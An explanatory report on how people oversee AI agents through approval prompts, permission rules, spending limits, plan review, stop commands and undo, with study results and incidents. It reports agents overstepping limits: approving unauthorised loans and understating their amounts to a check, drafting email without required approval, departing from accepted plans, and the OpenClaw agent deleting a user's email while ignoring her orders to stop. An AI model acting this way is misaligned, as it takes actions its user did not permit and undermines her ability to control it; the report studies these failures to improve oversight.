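The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on people's preferences cannot guarantee it if those people have stopped paying attention. They want developers to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing before training on those approvals. Planted commands could provide that measure. If users approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, a company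 that counted every approval as a success would reward its agent for 86 of every 100 dangerous commands it proposed.

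## Setting rules before the system acts

A standing rule is an instruction, given in advance, that an assistant may always take a certain kind of action, must never take it, or must ask first. "Allow" and "never" rules don't require the user's attention when the action comes up, so they work equally well when the user is tired, busy or asleep. With an "ask" rule, the user still has to answer an approval prompt at that point.

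Most rules also need limits. For the conference trip, the traveller might set these:

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At most $400 per flight | Which flight, and how many |
| Recipients | Email only the organiser and my manager | What the emails disclose |
| Data | Read my calendar for this week only | What the assistant can infer from it |
| Expiry | All permissions end on 12 March | What the assistant does before then |

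Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, build data limits from pairs of a resource and an action, such as reading the last five transactions on a card. They acknowledge that information can leak past these limits. For example, an agent that can see only this week's calendar still learns about next week if an event is labeled "weekly".

### One $50 rule in three stages

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for AI agents. It divides the process into three stages: specifying a rule, deriving an internal version that software can apply, and enforcing it. The traveller, for example, would specify a rule by telling her assistant, "Never spend over $50 without asking."

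Six of the 21 proposals let the user write a rule like this one in ordinary sentences. Five offer a fixed menu, and a menu of "always", "once" and "never" has no option for specifying the $50 amount. Another five have a model predict the rule, for instance from the user's request, instead of asking her to set one.

Her sentence leaves open whether the $50 includes delivery and booking fees, and whether it is a limit or a hint about what she wants to pay. An assistant that treats $50 as a target may pass over a good $20 option. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test for shopping agents, settles both points by expressing each budget as a cap, a rough target or a range, and comparing it with the final price after coupons and delivery.

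The traveller probably thought of her rule as a restriction, but it also permits any purchase up to $50. Like her $400 limit on flights, it sets no total, so her assistant could make ten purchases of $45 without asking. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an office purchasing agent that also has a daily limit of $250, which a third $90 purchase would break.

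Next, the sentence has to become a condition such as "if the charge exceeds $50, ask". Language models are good at producing rules in a valid form. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model translated 607 written policies for coding agents, and every translation compiled on the first or second attempt. But a rule can compile and still be wrong, as "if the charge exceeds $50, refuse" or "if the charge exceeds $500, ask" would be here. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that models' translations are usually valid in form but much less often right in meaning. In one test from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model translated an airline's policy ten times, and only three versions handled every trial correctly. Many of the failures came from a single task, in which the translated rules checked for particular cancellation reasons and did not match the customer's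 phrasing.

One remedy is to translate the rule back into plain words and compare the result with the original. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this with planted errors. The comparison caught all 120 cases in which a permission had become a prohibition or the reverse, and 86.7% of the cases with the wrong action. When the researchers applied it to 1,148 real translated rules, along with some automatic checks, five errors got through. Three were rules that had lost a condition, as the traveller's rule would if "without asking" dropped out.

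The system must also recognise which actions count as spending. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. The test deliberately included hard cases, so everyday error rates may be lower.

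The simplest way to enforce the rule is to put it in the model's instructions, which works surprisingly well. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three models written rules about when to act and when to ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and every error was an unnecessary question. Models without explicit rules were much less dependable. All ten models in the main study asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging someone else's proposed action. One model asked in 47.5% of cases when judging but in 4.2% when carrying out the task itself.

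A rule that exists only in a model's instructions has no effect if it is left out. *Janus* (2026) reports a test in which a model could approve loans up to a limit. The model complied when its instructions included the limit, but when they didn't, it approved as many as six loans it had no authority to approve. A separate software check refused all six, but that check relied on the amount the model declared. In runs with a simulated reviewer who approved everything, the check stopped 41 loans whose declared amount was over the limit but allowed payment of seven whose amount the model had understated.

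A spending check therefore has to read the amount from the payment itself, which is also the point of signed purchase authorisations. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, adds the new charge to what the agent has already spent that day and withholds payment if the total exceeds the daily budget:

spent today + new charge ≤ daily budget

The check also has to run on the final amount. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurance application that passes a check against a $250,000 limit when its amount is $210,000. Another document then adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check. Similarly, the traveller's $46 ticket could pass the check and then cost $53 after a booking fee.

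If all three stages work, a $53 charge produces an approval prompt, and the traveller still has to read it.

### Constant prompts or an opaque reviewer

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 proposals, and no proposal had all three. Twelve required little work from the user, eleven used a formal language or something equally rigorous for their rules, and twelve enforced their rules with a method that gives the same answer every time.

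The proposals were weakest at letting users change their minds. Only six clearly let a user change or revoke a permission later, and two of those only between sessions. Two others learn from the user's decisions but give her no way to prevent or undo that learning. A working "remove" button can also mislead users. In Sharma and Grossman's system, for example, an agent may act if its remaining permissions together cover the request. A user who removes access to January's card transactions may not realise that a separate permission for the five latest transactions still covers some of them.

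Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026:

| Agent | What the user could set | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | A model sometimes gave the approval itself |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders | No way to withdraw access within a session |
| ChatGPT (chat mode) | Approval of each action | No way to approve in advance |
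| ChatGPT (agent mode) | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the permission chat mode required |
| Codex | Manual approval or automatic review | Automatic review applied to every tool in the session |

In the most troubling case, they set Claude to "Needs approval" and it created an email draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only stricter setting was "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time.

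Users of these products often had to choose between answering constant prompts and trusting a model whose criteria they could not see or adjust. Some of these details are already out of date. For example, OpenAI now describes four permission levels for connected apps, though these still would not let the traveller enter an amount such as $50.

### Yan's experiment with user-written rules

Users might avoid this choice by writing rules themselves. Yan tested such rules against two alternatives in August 2026, using the simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had not already allowed. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.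 Five harmless actions, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, belonged to no category and ran automatically for this group.

| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
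| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions.

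The rules reduced the number of prompts. Judging by Yan's timings, participants spent about 31 seconds on setup, or eight seconds per rule, and then about 98 seconds answering prompts. Spread over many days, the setup time would be negligible, but in this short session the total saving of 12.9 seconds could easily have been due to chance (the interval runs from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 lost).

The participants came from UserTesting, an online research panel, and received $10 for about 11 minutes. Yan excluded eight of 121 submissions under criteria fixed beforehand. Only the first participants were randomly assigned to a group, which is a more serious limitation. Because the rules group was small, Yan then recruited more people for that group alone, and these later recruits make up 19 of its 35 members.

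The result was if anything stronger in the initial randomised sample of 94 people, so the later recruits did not create the effect. In that sample, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved every action (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the group with the model (4.4 to 33.5). But the sample included only 16 rule-writers, and an even split would have put about 31 in that group. If some rule-writers gave up before finishing, those who stayed may have differed from the other groups.

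### Did participants fail to commit?

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Yan concludes that people expressed a preference without committing to a decision. Under their rules, users were prompted about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions and approved 133. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules, bringing the total that went through to 148.

This explains why the rules gave little protection, but not why the group did worse than people with no rules. The whole shortfall comes from the rule-writers answering prompts more leniently than the first group. Someone who chooses "ask" sees the same prompt and two buttons as the first group did. If the rule-writers had answered as that group did, they would have approved about 81 of the 199 actions. Together with the 15 automatic blocks, they would have stopped about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than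 the first group.

Some of that leniency may arise because the participants most opposed to a kind of action could choose "never" and so were not counted among those who saw prompts for it. But the 40% in the table includes the actions that their "never" rules blocked, so this cannot explain the overall gap. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, or led them to see a prompt as a sign that the system was working, but the experiment tested neither idea. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so they could not have detected the problem from how in control they felt.

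Before the simulated day, every participant answered two example questions in each category. Of the rule-writers' 114 "ask" rules, 51 came from people who had answered "ask" both times, and 53 came from people whose two answers differed. Only ten came from people who had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, so most of the "ask" rules were not a failure to commit to "allow" or "never".

The 53 mixed cases point to a problem with the categories. In three of the four, one example involved something the user had requested, such as a small fee needed to finish a booking, and the other involved something she had not, such as an optional extra. A person can sensibly want to allow the fee but not the extra, and a single rule for "spend money" can't express that. In the fourth category, private information, both examples were unrequested, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". If all 35 had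 chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach instead of 40%, without losing any necessary actions. Participants could not have known this in advance, and in real life such a rule would sometimes block actions the user needs.

People seem more willing to give lasting answers to narrower questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans whether an assistant could share particular pieces of data for particular tasks. Participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so 44.5% of their answers were lasting ones, compared with 18.6% of Yan's rules. The studies differ in other ways, and Wu and colleagues had asked people to train an assistant, which encourages lasting answers. But the details of the request clearly affected the answers. For travel tasks, participants chose "always" 43.9%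 of the time for the calendar tool and 17.8% for cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans.

Settled answers can still be wrong. Participants often shared data that the task did not need, and they did so 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it.

### Why 60% in one study and 13.6% in another

Plainer wording and more frequent bad actions probably explain part of the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Session length cannot explain much of it, since the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session.

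The participants' tasks may matter most. Yan told people "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", so answering prompts was their whole task. Anthropic's testers believed they were in a coding study, and each prompt interrupted their coding. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions, five of which described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for. Those questions were close to a briefing on what to look out for, which real users don't get. An experiment that gave Yan's participants other work to finish and left out the opening questions would show how much of the 60% depends on undivided attention.

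### Rules that settle everything

Developers who use coding agents tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written by hand a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly all the rule-writers had let the agent run almost any command. Otherwise, nearly half had.

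*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 coding-agent setups in public software projects and found similarly broad permissions in 67 of them (2.5%). This is much lower than Anthropic's figure, but it counts the settings people publish with a project, while Anthropic counts the ones they write for themselves.

Kapner and colleagues' findings at first included rules that allow every use of `find`, a file-search command that can also delete files and run programs. Claude Code still asks before using `find` to delete files or run programs, but their scanner and the program they wrote to check it both missed this exception. Correcting the error removed 62 findings. Ordinary users can hardly be expected to work out what a rule permits from its text when security researchers can misread it.

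Some users want firm limits. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. When asked which permissions they would never grant, 61.7% named access to sensitive data and 56.1% named administrator rights. Some of the people they interviewed approve nearly everything in advance but keep passwords or certain commands off limits.

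Yan's participants decided too little in advance and many of these developers decided too much, but both groups may have lacked a convenient middle option. "Always allow Python" takes a few seconds to write, while "Allow Python in this folder, without internet access, until Friday" takes longer, and the tool may not support it. When Claude Code uses automatic review, it ignores the broadest "allow" rules, because they would let commands skip the reviewer, and applies them again when the user switches modes. This is probably safer, but a rule can stop working even though the settings file hasn't changed, so the product should tell the user when that happens.

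### Design choices

The evidence is strongest for enforcing numerical limits in ordinary software, using the final charge and a running total. A spending rule should therefore include two limits, one per purchase and one per day or trip, and state whether they include fees. After the traveller types her $50 rule, the assistant could reply: "I can make any number of purchases up to $50 each, including fees, without asking. Do you also want a daily limit?" Translating a rule back into plain words catches many errors, and this reply would also show her that she hadn't limited her total spending.

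Support for narrower categories is good but less direct, and it is strongest for separating what the user requested from what she did not. Someone has to judge what she requested, and a model may judge wrongly when her request is ambiguous. Limits on recipients and amounts avoid this problem because software can check them exactly. The main argument for a list of current permissions with a working "remove" button is that many systems lack one. Because permissions overlap, the list should show what the agent can still do after each removal.

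Yan proposes several features that the experiment did not test. An interface could show sample actions beside each option, so that people see what "ask" will send back to them. It could let a reversible action go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. It could also detect repeated approvals and suggest a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one person. However, Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A permanent rule could therefore be based on requests the user approved without reading.

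Software could also predict the user's decisions so that she doesn't have to write rules. Wu and colleagues' model predicted people's data-sharing choices with 85.1% accuracy, so it got about one in seven wrong. It also learned from people who often shared too much data, and it would repeat that mistake.

Expiry dates are an obvious safeguard against forgotten permissions, and some already exist. Claude Code cancels the tool permissions that come with an add-on "skill" when the user sends their next message. None of these studies measured whether expiry protects people or just makes them grant the same permission again. Researchers would need weeks of ordinary use with real money to find out, or to learn whether people improve their rules after a bad purchase.

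## Reviewing plans, interrupting work and undoing results

Rules written in advance cannot cover every choice in a task. While the assistant is working, the traveller can still change its plan, stop it or take over, and undo some of what it has done.

A plan lists an agent's proposed steps. For the conference trip, the plan might be to search for fares, keep the six cheapest, and buy the cheapest with at most one stop. The traveller could change the last step to "nonstop, if it costs less than $100 extra". The agent would then buy fare B, which she could not have made it do just by answering "Buy fare A?"

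### Why users reject 39% of plans

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents this as evidence that users scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but the gap could also arise without any extra scrutiny, because a plan contains many more decisions than a single command. If users have a 3% chance of disliking each decision, a plan with 16 independent decisions has a 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39% chance of containing at least one they dislike.

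Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers planned one software feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another with a new review tool. In the ordinary modes, they sent back 21 of 39 plan versions, and every developer eventually accepted a plan.

Plans are probably wrong more often than routine commands, too. The ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed beforehand tended to give small changes straight to the agent and ask for plans when a task was large or unfamiliar.

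The other two explanations look weaker. Plans should cause less fatigue because they come less often, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even before they began to tire. Plans may be easier to judge than shell commands, but six of the ten practitioners described skimming or rushing through them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Rejection rates also vary between products. Engineers using a tool called HULA approved 82% of its plans.

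Like the 97% approval rate for commands, the 39% figure doesn't show whether users reject the right plans. A tester would have to mix flawed plans with good ones to find out.

### Studies of joint planning

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) came close to such a test. It gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking a flight, with an agent built on GPT-3.5. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans. In a separate split, about half supervised each step as the agent carried it out.

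The 127 people who could not edit the plans distrusted flawed ones about as often as sound ones, roughly 13% of the time. Some of the flaws were minor, and one flawed plan still led to the right result about three times in four. But the currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them, and 84% of these people still trusted the plan.

Editing the plan raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to about 12%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing lowered the rate from 92% to about 78%. Supervising the steps helped most on the Japan trip task, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. The plan for that task was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request.

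The study used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and participants had to learn a strict plan format, so some of the damage from their edits was probably formatting errors. Still, it is by far the largest of the planning studies, and its results give little reason to think that an edit box alone improves plans.

Editing should help more when the user knows something the agent doesn't. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. Working alone on 162 test questions, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. This rose to 51.9% when a model with notes on how to solve each question played the user. The agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks, but the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so better planning accounts for only part of the gain.

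In a 12-person study of the same system, seven participants edited plans before the agent began, usually to add personal preferences. These seem to be the same sessions in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recorded the incomplete pizza order and the miscalculated aquarium savings. Participants could get the plan they wanted and still miss a mistake in how the agent carried it out.

*Cocoa* (2024) tested a shared plan with 16 researchers, who used it and a chat window running a similar agent for tasks from their own projects. The researchers edited 28 of 86 plan steps and found the agent easier to steer with the plan than through chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5). Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Several participants ran the plan one step at a time so that they could correct an early result before later steps built on it. Seven participants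 then used the system for a week and kept more steps for themselves than in the lab, especially steps that needed judgement.

Felder and colleagues' tool, Waypoint, marks the agent's assumptions and decisions so that a developer can comment on each one or reject it. Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary modes. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and six times in the ordinary modes. They felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. However, the quiz had only three questions and 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

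### When the agent departs from the plan

The main objection to plan review is that the agent may not follow the accepted plan. Felder and colleagues had agents build all 32 planned features, then checked whether the agents had followed 51 requests that developers had added to the accepted plans. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with Waypoint and 11 of 18 in the ordinary modes. Six of the seven requests they dropped in the ordinary modes concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages, which help a developer find other mistakes.

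*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a model to collect 6,623 failures that users had described on Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent had departed from an approved or expected plan. Because the sample includes only reported failures, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests why agents depart from their plans. A plan is usually "only *advisory* and without enforcement". It is text near the start of a record that fills up with error messages and file contents. The model chooses each step based on the whole record, so the plan's influence may fade as the record grows. The paper analyses 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair software, most of them under some version of a four-step plan: find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and check the fix. It scores how many of the planned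 steps each agent took, whether it took them in order, and whether it added others. In one run, the agent skipped both testing steps and its repair failed. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so following a plan exactly isn't always desirable.

One reply to the objection is that an agent should ask for approval again when it departs from its plan. In *Magentic-UI*, an agent that finds its plan no longer works returns to planning, and the user must approve the new plan. Felder and colleagues likewise recommend asking again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

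This works only if something detects the departure, and the agent may not report it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) therefore tests whether separate monitors can find important choices that an agent never showed the user. Asking the user too many questions would also bring back approval fatigue. Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found it excessive to have to approve a change they had requested.

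A sensible rule is for the agent to ask again only before changing something the user relied on, such as the price, date, recipient or cancellation terms. If the nonstop flight sells out, the agent should consult the traveller before buying fare A, but it can search the airlines in a different order without asking. Ordinary software can check many of these terms by comparing the final order with the accepted plan.

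Users who approve a plan still need a final check before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. For example, a user could approve the plan "Book the nonstop on 9 March", and the agent could still enter 9 May.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that an agent had kept deleting her email while she told it to stop. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini in her home and took her instructions by chat message.

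Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed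 all the processes on the host". The agent's reply included an apology and a promise that it would not happen again.

TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The command described above moved email to the trash, where users can normally recover it for a few weeks, so the deletion may not have been permanent.

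Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but the software also seems to be at fault. Her instruction existed only in the text the model was working from, so the restriction no longer applied once compaction removed the instruction. The agent's promise could be lost in the same way. If she had given the agent permission to read the mailbox but not to delete from it, compaction could not have changed that. Weeks of successful testing did not expose the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

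OpenClaw already let users stop a task by sending certain messages, probably including a plain "stop", but none of the messages in her screenshot was just that word. Just after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of messages that abort a run, adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". OpenClaw's current help page lists all three orders she typed. The software now acts on these phrases without depending on the model to obey them, which is an improvement. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my email" might still fail. With a stop button, a panicking user would not have to guess the right words.

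### What "stop" has to stop

Agents can't be relied on to stop themselves either. Agents that kept running without making progress were the largest category in Mittal and colleagues' collection, at 15.4%. One user described an agent that had tried to stop itself 294 times.

Stopping the main agent may also leave other work running. Besides `/stop`, OpenClaw's *Slash commands* page lists a separate command for aborting sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, `/stop` in its Hermes agent ends background processes, while `/queue` holds a message until the agent has finished its current response. If a user queues a correction by mistake, the agent may finish the action she wanted to prevent.

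Turning the computer off may only postpone the work. Willison noted that when Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork, its general-purpose agent, a task that came due while the computer was asleep would run automatically when the computer woke. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) say that some interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is convenient after a crash, but not when someone restarted the program to stop a task.

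A complete stop would cover at least the following:

| What may still be active | What "stop" should do |
|---|---|
| The step under way | Abort it if that is safe, otherwise finish it, and tell the user which happened |
| Queued actions | Delete them |
| Sub-agents and background processes | Stop them as well |
| Scheduled runs and automatic restarts | Hold them until the user says to continue |
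| Access to accounts | Offer to withdraw it |

When a user interrupts an assistant, the step under way is the hardest to handle. Suppose the assistant is moving a traveller to a later flight, and she presses "Stop" after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. The product should immediately show her that she has no ticket and offer to finish the change or, if possible, restore the old booking.

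Users often want to correct an agent without ending the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a requirement midway, and found that strong models still had difficulty adapting. Users can avoid this problem by taking over the browser. People using Magentic-UI took over when, for example, the agent searched for hotels on a blog or chose Monday prices after they had asked for a weekend. Some also preferred to type sensitive information themselves.

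To stop or correct an agent in time, the user has to notice the problem. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) described switching between an agent's written plan and its live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists live monitoring among four kinds of developer oversight, but Felder and colleagues note that developers rarely do it. The 73 agent users in Mittal and colleagues' survey also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. For bulk actions, it would be safer if the software paused automatically, for instance after the first ten deletions, and showed the user what the agent had done.

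### Which actions can be undone

Undo can mean restoring the agent's own state or reversing its effects on the world. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user restore an agent's earlier memory with a request in plain language, but it does not reverse effects on outside services. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context from a saved checkpoint and also restores its working environment. This can bring back a file, but it cannot take back an email that someone has already read. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments.

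If an agent can't restore the previous state, it may be able to compensate with another action, such as requesting a refund. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. For the trip, that might mean cancelling the taxi, then the hotel, then the flight. Compensation often doesn't reverse every effect. For example, the user may still owe a fee, or a colleague may have already rearranged her day.

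The table below sorts ten everyday actions by how far a user can typically reverse them, though terms vary between services.

| Action | Reversible? | What limits the undo |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a document with version history | Fully | The service must still have the old version |
| Move an email to the trash | Fully | The service empties the trash after a while |
| Book a hotel room with free cancellation | Fully | The cancellation deadline |
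| Move a meeting with colleagues | Partly | They have already seen the new time |
| Buy a jacket online | Partly | Return postage and the wait for a refund |
| Buy a non-refundable plane ticket | Partly | Often only a short cancellation period |
| Publish a post | Partly | Other people may have copied it |
| Send an email | Never | Only a delay before sending can help |
| Give a website a passport number | Never | The website keeps the number |
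| Permanently delete a photo with no backup | Never | No copy is left |

Whether an action can be undone can depend on how much time has passed. Gmail's "undo send" works by delaying the message for up to 30 seconds. US rules have long required airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel a booking free of charge for 24 hours, if the flight is at least a week away. A "non-refundable" ticket may therefore be refundable on the first day, and an approval prompt should include this information. EU consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but flights and hotel rooms for specific dates are exceptions.

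The effects of other actions depend on circumstances that the action's name does not reveal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that adding an outside guest to a meeting, which looks like a harmless calendar edit, also sends that person the meeting details. Some commands that reset a software project destroy unsaved work but otherwise do little damage. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now receives the project's status before deciding on such a command.

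Undoing changes can also cause damage. If the traveller restores Monday's copy of her calendar to remove an agent's mistake, she may lose the appointments she added on Tuesday. Reversing individual changes is safer, but the product must have recorded them separately.

### When undo can replace a prompt

People accept undo in place of approval for minor actions. Six of the 12 Magentic-UI participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, while four wanted to approve actions such as payments. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, which make many actions reversible.

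The earlier rule for prompts, which compares the loss prevented (*p* × *c* × *L*) with the cost of the interruption (*k*), also extends to undo. If the user notices a share *d* of bad actions in time to reverse them, and reversing one costs *U*, then undo is better than a prompt when:

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *U*) > *p* × *c* × *L* − *k*

In the earlier example of a 0.1% chance of losing $500, a prompt that catches 60% of bad actions was worth 22 cents after subtracting the cost of the interruption. If reversing an action costs $5, undo is better than that prompt when the user notices at least 45% of the bad actions. A prompt that catches 13.6% costs more than it saves, so undo is better even if the user notices almost none. These figures assume that reading the notice of what the agent did takes no time. If it takes as long as answering a prompt, the user has to notice slightly more bad actions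 than the prompt would catch, about 61% in the first case and 14% in the second.

None of these studies measured how many bad actions people notice afterwards, and that number must depend heavily on when they look. A 30-second delay may be enough for someone who has just pressed "Send", but it is useless if her agent sends the email while she is asleep. For agents, the undo period should start when the user sees a notice of the action. An assistant could keep the night's emails as drafts, show them to her in the morning, and send them half an hour later unless she objects. It can't delay a hotel's cancellation deadline, so it should book a room only if she will have enough time to check the booking before then.

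## Checking that a setting changes what the product does

When a traveller undoes a calendar change, she can see the old time come back, but most settings that steer feeds and assistants have no visible effect that confirms they worked. If she presses "Not interested" under a video of a plane crash the week before a flight, the video disappears, which shows only that the app removed that one video. To find out whether the button did anything more, she would have to know what the app would have shown her if she hadn't pressed it.

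### What each control reaches

A feed works in much the same stages as the flight search. The system collects data about the user, filters out some items, ranks the rest and displays the top few. A control can act at any of these stages, and users often can't tell which from its label. The usual arrangement is below, though a company can build any of these controls differently.

| Control | Where it usually acts | What may stay the same |
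|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | Ranking, as one signal among many | Later viewing can outweigh it |
| "Don't recommend channel", blocked keywords | Filtering | The same subject can arrive from other channels or in other words |
| Topic choices | Ranking | The user's viewing still counts |
| Written requests ("fewer plane crashes this week") | Ranking or filtering, depending on how a model translates them | Items the model doesn't recognise as covered |
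| Deleting watch history or an assistant's memory | Input data | Summaries and inferences the system has already drawn |
| Personalisation off | Input to the ranking | The company may still collect the data |
| AI features off | Sometimes the processing, sometimes only the display | A hidden assistant may still read the user's files |

Blocking a channel sets a rule, so if even one video from that channel appears, the rule has failed. "Not interested" is closer to evidence, which the system weighs against the other data it has about the user. A written request can be either, and it can be mistranslated, like the traveller's $50 spending rule. If the user asks for no aviation videos this week, a model could miss "this week" and hide them permanently.

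Switches that turn AI features off are the hardest to check from outside. An email app could stop showing summaries while its model still processes the mail. A tester can put an invented fact in an email while the feature is off, then look for that fact in suggested replies or the assistant's answers. If it appears, the switch hid the summaries but didn't stop the processing. If it doesn't, the app may still be processing the mail without visible results, and only someone with access to the company's systems can rule that out.

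### A test with a comparison group

For a feed, a fair test needs two groups that differ only in whether they use the control:

1. Define an unwanted item before the test starts, for example "any video about a plane crash".
2. Create accounts with identical histories, or recruit real users and assign them to groups at random.
3. Have one group use the control. The other group behaves in the same way but sends no signal.
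4. Have people who don't know which group an item came from label it as wanted or unwanted.
5. Compare the share of unwanted items, then compare it again some weeks later.

Comparing one group before and after it uses the button is not enough to show that the button works. Interests fade and popular subjects change, so the number of crash videos may fall even if the button has no effect.

Suppose 40 of every 100 recommendations are unwanted in the comparison group, and 35 of every 100 are unwanted in the group that used the control. The control has prevented (40 − 35) ÷ 40 = 12.5% of the unwanted recommendations, or one in eight, and users still get the other seven.

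With only 100 recommendations per group, chance could easily produce this gap. The 95% interval runs from about 18 fewer unwanted items per 100 to about 8 more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40 to 35 unwanted items per 100, a tester needs about 1,470 recommendations per group if each recommendation is independent of the others. But recommendations to the same account resemble each other, which multiplies the number needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number per account and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 200 per account and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is about 11, so the tester needs roughly 80 accounts per group.

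### YouTube's buttons in 2022

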